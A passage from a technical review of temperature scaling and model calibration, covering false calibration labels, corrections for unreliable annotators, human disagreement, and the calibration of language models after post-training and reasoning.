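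The estimates in the table show roughly what a properly fitted temperature might have achieved. They assume that the unscaled networks' confidence was close to 1, so accuracy was about 1 minus the reported ECE. They also assume that the scaled network gives its top class a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Under these assumptions, most of Mixup's advantage disappears, and on CIFAR-100 with 50% false labels all of it does. The remaining differences partly reflect accuracy, which was higher with Mixup on both CIFAR datasets but lower on SVHN.

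The experiments also matched the theorem poorly. With two classes, scaling moves the output towards uniform, which is the right answer where the classes overlap. If the false image labels were spread evenly over the other classes, the ideal output for a dog photograph gives most of the probability to "dog" and equal shares to the rest, which a temperature can produce. A better test would confuse each class with only one or two others, and fit the temperature exactly.

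### False labels in the calibration set

The theorem concerns networks trained on conflicting labels. The labels used to fit the temperature can also be wrong, even when the network is sound. A correct prediction with a false label is scored as a confident mistake, so these labels push the fitted temperature up.

Suppose a ten-class network is right 95% of the time and its top logit is 6 higher than each of the others. Its confidence is 0.978, which is slightly too high. The table shows the best temperature when random wrong classes replace some of the calibration labels.

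| False calibration labels | Apparent accuracy | Fitted temperature | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 1.17 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 85.6% | 1.51 | 0.856 |
| 20% | 76.1% | 1.79 | 0.761 |
| 40% | 57.2% | 2.41 | 0.572 |

With 10% false labels, scaling turns an overconfidence of 3 percentage points into an underconfidence of 9 points. A larger calibration set would not help, because the additional labels would be wrong at the same rate. The developer could also miss this underconfidence, because the network would appear perfectly calibrated on a test set with the same share of false labels.

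Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found the same pattern in medical images. As the share of false calibration labels rose from 0% to 40%, the fitted temperature increased roughly linearly, as it does in the table above. Penso also proposed a correction. If a share ε of labels is false and the errors are spread evenly over K classes, then the apparent accuracy A′ in a confidence bin depends on the true accuracy A:

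A′ = (1 − ε)A + (ε / (K − 1))(1 − A)

The second term covers wrong predictions that happen to match a false label. Solving for A gives

A = (A′ − ε / (K − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε / (K − 1))

In the example with 10% false labels, this correction turns 85.6% back into 95%. Penso's method applies it to the accuracy of each bin, then chooses the temperature that brings average confidence closest to the corrected accuracies. The method doesn't need to identify which labels are false, which is a much harder problem.

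The next table gives ECE on correctly labelled test images for ResNet-50 networks trained on clean labels. In the calibration set, 20% of the labels are false, and the developer is assumed to know this rate.

| Images | Unscaled | Clean labels | False labels, uncorrected | False labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| Skin lesions | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.014 |
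| Colon tissue | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.025 |

Uncorrected scaling was worse than no scaling on all three datasets, and nearly ten times worse on skin lesions. The correction recovered most or all of the benefit of clean labels.

Real label errors are rarely spread so evenly. Penso therefore extended the method to use a noise matrix, which gives the probability that each true class receives each recorded label. The extended method tabulates how often each prediction occurs with each recorded label, then multiplies this table by the inverse of the noise matrix. The result estimates how often each prediction occurs with each true label, and accuracy can be calculated from it.

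A developer usually has to estimate the matrix, and this can fail. In further tests, Penso estimated it while training the network on labels that were false at the same rate. On colon tissue with 20% false labels, the ECE was 0.026 with the estimated matrix and 0.125 with uncorrected scaling. On chest X-rays with 5% false labels, it was 0.129 with the estimated matrix, 0.057 with uncorrected scaling and 0.043 with the true matrix. More than 60% of those X-rays belonged to a single class, "no finding", and Penso attributes the failure to the lack of a reliable way to estimate the matrix when classes are so unbalanced.

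### Several unreliable annotators

Repeated labels for the same input provide another way to estimate error rates. Majority voting doesn't remove all the errors. If three annotators each err independently 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Hanada and Futami (2026) instead correct each annotator's labels before measuring calibration, in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*.

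They consider two classes, such as healthy (0) and ill (1). An annotator marks a share a of healthy cases as ill, and a share b of ill cases as ill. The corrected label is

U = (recorded label − a) / (b − a)

For an annotator with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. These values make no sense for a single patient, but they average to the right value across many patients. If half of the patients in a confidence bin are ill, the annotator marks 45% of the bin as ill, and the corrected labels average (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.5. Comparing these averages with the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of the true ECE. Hanada and Futami also use the corrected labels to recalibrate the classifier, either by fitting a corrected loss or by replacing the probabilities in each bin.

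When annotators are inaccurate, the correction makes the average very noisy unless the bin contains many cases. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, for example, the corrected labels are 3 and −2.

To find a and b without true labels, Hanada and Futami split the cases into those with high and low predicted probabilities. In each group, they count how often each of two annotators says "ill" and how often both do, which gives six rates. There are also six unknowns: the two error rates of each annotator and the share of ill patients in each group. Hanada and Futami prove that the six rates determine the six unknowns if both annotators are better than chance, their errors are independent, and the two groups contain different shares of ill patients. With three or more informative annotators, the pattern of agreement can be enough without splitting the cases.

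On benchmarks with partly simulated annotations, the corrected ECE closely followed the ECE calculated from true labels. The corrected recalibration substantially improved calibration, while recalibrating to the uncorrected annotations sometimes made it worse.

The method assumes that, within each true class, an annotator's error rate does not depend on the classifier's score. This is doubtful for atypical and ambiguous inputs, which tend to be hard for both people and networks. If annotators err mostly where the network is also unsure, a single pair of error rates will correct too little on those cases and too much on the easy ones.

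*LWCal* (2026) needs no error rates. It gives less weight to calibration examples whose labels contradict the classifier's score, and applies this to Platt scaling and two other methods on tabular data. But a label can also contradict the score because the classifier is wrong, which accounts for about a third of the contradictions in the ten-class example with 10% false labels. Ignoring all contradictions would remove all evidence of overconfidence, and the fitted temperature would fall towards zero. A more cautious version has a fallback for data with many apparent contradictions.

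### When people disagree about the right answer

These corrections treat disagreement between annotators as error, which is reasonable if each patient either has the disease or does not. When an input is ambiguous, the disagreement may be what the classifier should predict. If 70% of people read a scrawled digit as 1 and the rest read it as 7, a majority vote records only "1". A network that always predicts the majority answer then appears to make no mistakes, and fitting the temperature pushes its confidence towards 100% when it should be 70%. Using one randomly chosen person's answer as the label would avoid this bias, because the average loss over such labels equals the loss against the full distribution of answers.

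*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI takes sentence pairs from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, and contains 100 human judgements for each pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

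Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned three small language models, with 66 million to 340 million parameters, on SNLI or MNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature for each network by minimising NLL on ordinary validation data with one label per example, and another by minimising the Brier score against the human label distributions on half of CIFAR-10H or ChaosNLI. Dogah then compared them on the other half, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

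The temperature fitted to human distributions was higher than the ordinary temperature in all nine comparisons. The ratio between them was 1.26 to 1.32 for images and about 2.2 to 3.48 for text. The table gives the Brier score against the human distributions and the ECE against the single most common label.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Brier: single labels | Brier: human labels | ECE: single labels | ECE: human labels |
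|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 89% | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI part | 75% | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| BERT-base, SNLI part | 71% | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| BERT-large, SNLI part | 53% | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.155 | 0.060 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI part | 50% | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.041 |
| BERT-base, MNLI part | 53% | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.204 | 0.054 |
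| BERT-large, MNLI part | 52% | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.054 |

Fitting to human distributions improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 for images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for text (0.079 on average). Dogah attributes the difference to greater ambiguity in language, and concludes that single labels lead developers to smooth their predictions too little.

The design mixes this effect with another, because the two temperatures were fitted to different examples as well as different kinds of label. ChaosNLI consists of examples that people find ambiguous. Networks make more mistakes on such examples, so they would need a higher temperature there even with single labels. The ECE columns support this explanation, since the ordinary temperature was evidently wrong for those examples with either kind of label. In five of the six text comparisons, the temperature fitted to human distributions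 also gave a lower ECE against the most common label. On the MNLI part, it cut DistilBERT's ECE from 0.241 to 0.041.

The image comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because ordinary CIFAR-10 validation images resemble those in CIFAR-10H. The difference in that comparison was small. For text, fitting a third temperature to the most common labels on the same half of ChaosNLI would separate the two causes. Isotonic regression also left a gap in all nine comparisons, but Dogah fitted it on the same two sets of data, so that result does not separate the causes either.

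There is only weak evidence that the gap grows with network size. On the SNLI part, the gap rose from 0.045 for the smallest model to 0.053 for the largest, but accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. On the MNLI part, the smallest model had a larger gap than the largest. Dogah considers the MNLI part inconclusive because accuracy there was only 50% to 53%. The paper describes this as near chance, but random guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time.

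## Language models: temperature and confidence in token probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The model is therefore a classifier with many thousands of classes, and its logits can be divided by a temperature as in any other classifier.

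Temperature has two unrelated uses in language models. Developers sometimes calibrate a model by fitting the temperature on data so that the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. Much more often, as Mattei and Loureiro note, users set the temperature by hand to make the generated text more or less varied.

### Confidence in a token and in an answer

When the answer to a question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. Researchers usually apply the softmax to the option letters alone, which can hide uncertainty. Suppose none of a question's four options is right, and the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to A, 0.01 to each other letter, and nearly all the rest to the word "None". A softmax over the four letters alone gives a confidence of 0.57 in A.

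In free text, one answer can have many wordings, so its probability can be spread over several first tokens. Asked for the capital of France, a model might start with "Paris" (0.5), "It's" (0.3) or "The" (0.2). If the second and third openings lead to Paris 90% of the time, the answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.95, although no first token has a probability above 0.5. Token-level calibration compares each token's probability with how often that token comes next, while answer-level calibration compares the total probability of all the wordings of an answer with how often the answer is right.

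Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings requires many samples. The geometric mean of a response's token probabilities is a score that requires only one, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes it as the most common baseline. When a model writes out long reasoning first, researchers may count only the tokens of the final answer.

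### Before and after post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text, using cross-entropy loss. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that RLHF models looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. It warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

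Later papers often cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as early evidence that post-training harms calibration. GPT-4's base and post-trained versions had the same average accuracy on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the worse calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with over 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer. They took the largest group's answer as the model's prediction and that group's share of the responses as its confidence. The test included trivia, difficult factual questions, and school and competition mathematics.

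The base models mentioned earlier were well calibrated when they answered at once, whether in one word or a full sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

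Writing out reasoning before the answer also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models. For the base version of Qwen3-14B on competition problems, a smoothed version of ECE rose from 0.030 for immediate answers to 0.202 after reasoning. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but might appear in only 30 of the 50 samples.

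Nakkiran and colleagues explain both effects through the training loss. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when its answer-level confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers, and training should already have made this easy improvement. But the model can only make that shift from the first token on if it has an internal estimate of how likely it is to end at each answer. When the answer comes after long reasoning, it usually has no such estimate. The researchers tested this explanation by training small add-ons for five base models to output the final answer distribution immediately. The add-ons failed for the same models and response styles that were badly calibrated.

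### Rewards and entropy bonuses

Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to be calibrated. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6.

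Developers often add an entropy bonus, which is the entropy penalty under another name: the model maximises its reward plus β times the entropy of its output. The best output is then

pₖ = exp(rₖ / β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / β)

where rₖ is the average reward for answer k. This is a softmax with rewards for logits and β for a temperature. In the example, β = 0.49 gives the right confidence of 0.60. With the same β, however, an answer that is right 90% of the time gets 0.84, and one that is right 99% of the time gets 0.88. No single β calibrates all three.

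The entropy bonus is meant to keep the model trying different responses, not to improve calibration. In language models, it usually applies to token entropy, which a model can raise by varying its wording while its answer stays the same. These arguments are based on the form of the objective, and only an experiment could show how much a bonus changes calibration.

### Fitting a temperature for many tasks

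Fitting a temperature is harder for a language model than for an image classifier, because users give it tasks that have no labelled data. This problem existed before chatbots. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of the text models BERT and RoBERTa on familiar data, while label smoothing helped on unfamiliar data.

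Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, add a network layer that predicts a separate temperature for every token from the model's last hidden features. They train the layer on general instructions with model-written responses. When the language model's top token matches the response, the target is that token. Any other top token, even a reasonable synonym, counts as an error, and the target is then uniform over the vocabulary.

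The table gives ECE for two post-trained models. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, TriviaQA has factual questions, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions.

| Model and questions | Unscaled | One temperature | Per-token temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
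| Qwen-7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

Overconfidence was worst on misconceptions, where human-written text often supports the wrong answer. The per-token method helped most there in absolute terms, but it sometimes lost useful information. With a larger Llama model on TriviaQA, it had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185).

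Xie and colleagues suggest that a single temperature works badly because most tokens in a response do not carry the answer. If so, the problem is largely in the data used to fit the temperature. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) measured an average ECE of 0.260 for the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU without scaling. Fitting a temperature for each subject on that subject's own labelled questions reduced the average to 0.062, while fitting it on the other 56 subjects reduced it to 0.119.

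One method sets the temperature for a new task without labels from that task. A small network, trained on other tasks that do have labels, estimates a temperature from the language model's features on each question, and the average of these estimates becomes the temperature for the whole task. On MMLU, the method had a calibration error of 0.078, and it beat ordinary temperature scaling when a subject had fewer than about 30 labelled questions. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection, it was not clearly better than a temperature fitted on the other tasks.

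Shen and colleagues also tried using each question's own estimate, but the shared average did slightly but consistently better, which suggests that stable estimates work better than flexible ones. The best version of the method therefore lowers confidence for a task as a whole and cannot single out an atypical question within it.

On newer models, the base model can replace the missing labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fit one temperature to a post-trained model by comparing it with its base version on unlabelled multiple-choice questions. Where the two models agree on the answer, the temperature brings the post-trained probabilities close to the base model's. Where they disagree, matching probabilities would force down confidence in an answer that the base model didn't choose, so the method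 instead matches how steadily support for the chosen answer builds up across the network's later layers.

| Post-trained model | ECE, unscaled | ECE, base model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.052 |

For Qwen, a temperature fitted on labels did hardly better, at 0.023. A single temperature can therefore correct most of the average overconfidence that post-training causes on exam questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less favourable case, with an error of 0.195 after DPO, 0.113 with a fitted temperature and 0.024 after further training with a calibration term. When trained on the calibration term alone, the model did no better than random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

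### Subjective and hard questions

The temperature itself has a limitation when questions have no clear answer. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) examined the confidence that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano stated in words when rating texts. The table gives ECE for two of the tasks, rating humour and how much control a text expresses (dominance).

| Model and task | As stated | Temperature | Platt scaling |
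|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, humour | 0.329 | 0.136 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5-nano, humour | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5-mini, dominance | 0.624 | 0.351 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5-nano, dominance | 0.446 | 0.327 | 0.007 |

A stated confidence has only two outcomes, right or wrong, so temperature scaling can lower it towards 0.5 but never below. Platt scaling adds an offset and can go lower. The Brier scores, here the squared gap between confidence and outcome, fit this explanation. For GPT-5-mini on dominance, the score after temperature scaling was 0.251, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would give, and the ECE after that scaling implies that the model was right only about 15% of the time. Platt scaling lowered the score to 0.130, about what a constant confidence of 0.15 would give, so the stated confidence apparently did almost nothing to separate right ratings from wrong ones.

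*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that, on scientific questions, language models put nearly all the first-token probability on one option, with extremely large logit gaps. It argues that temperature scaling is useless in this case because differences between such large gaps are mostly noise. A high enough temperature could still lower average confidence to match accuracy. But if those differences are mostly noise, the scaled confidence would be like the flat score in the ten-prediction example, which is calibrated on average but doesn't help find errors.

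Token entropy is also a less reliable sign of correctness on very hard problems. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) had Qwen3 models generate 1,024 solutions to competition problems at each temperature. On an easy problem, correct solutions had clearly lower average token entropy than wrong ones. On a hard problem that the 4-billion-parameter model solved only twice in 1,024 attempts, the correct solutions did not reliably have lower entropy. Two solutions are weak evidence, but they suggest that discarding high-entropy attempts could remove a rare correct solution.

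### When a higher temperature lowers the entropy

For a single prediction, entropy always rises with temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that this can fail for a sequence of just two tokens. In their example, the vocabulary has two tokens, here called A and B. The first token is A with probability 0.51. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.51, and after B, it is B with probability 0.99.

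The entropy of the sequence is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second given the first. Both steps in the table use the same temperature, as in text generators.

| T | Probability of A first | Entropy, first token | Average entropy, second token | Total entropy | Probability of B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 | 0.480 |
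| 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.501 | 1.194 | 0.450 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the total entropy because the model starts less often with A, which leads to an uncertain continuation, and more often with B, after which the second token is nearly certain. Confidence in the most likely sequence, B followed by B, rises from 0.401 to 0.485 as the temperature goes from 0.1 to 1.

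Applying the temperature to the probabilities of whole sequences would restore the usual behaviour, but it requires summing over every possible sequence. For a 20-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often the effect occurs in real language models.

Because of the same indirect link between tokens and answers, a token temperature can change which questions get the most confident answers, and this can improve confidence estimates. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted a single token temperature and measured confidence in whole answers. The fitted temperature improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones, and it worked better than temperatures fixed in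 advance and more flexible token-level corrections.
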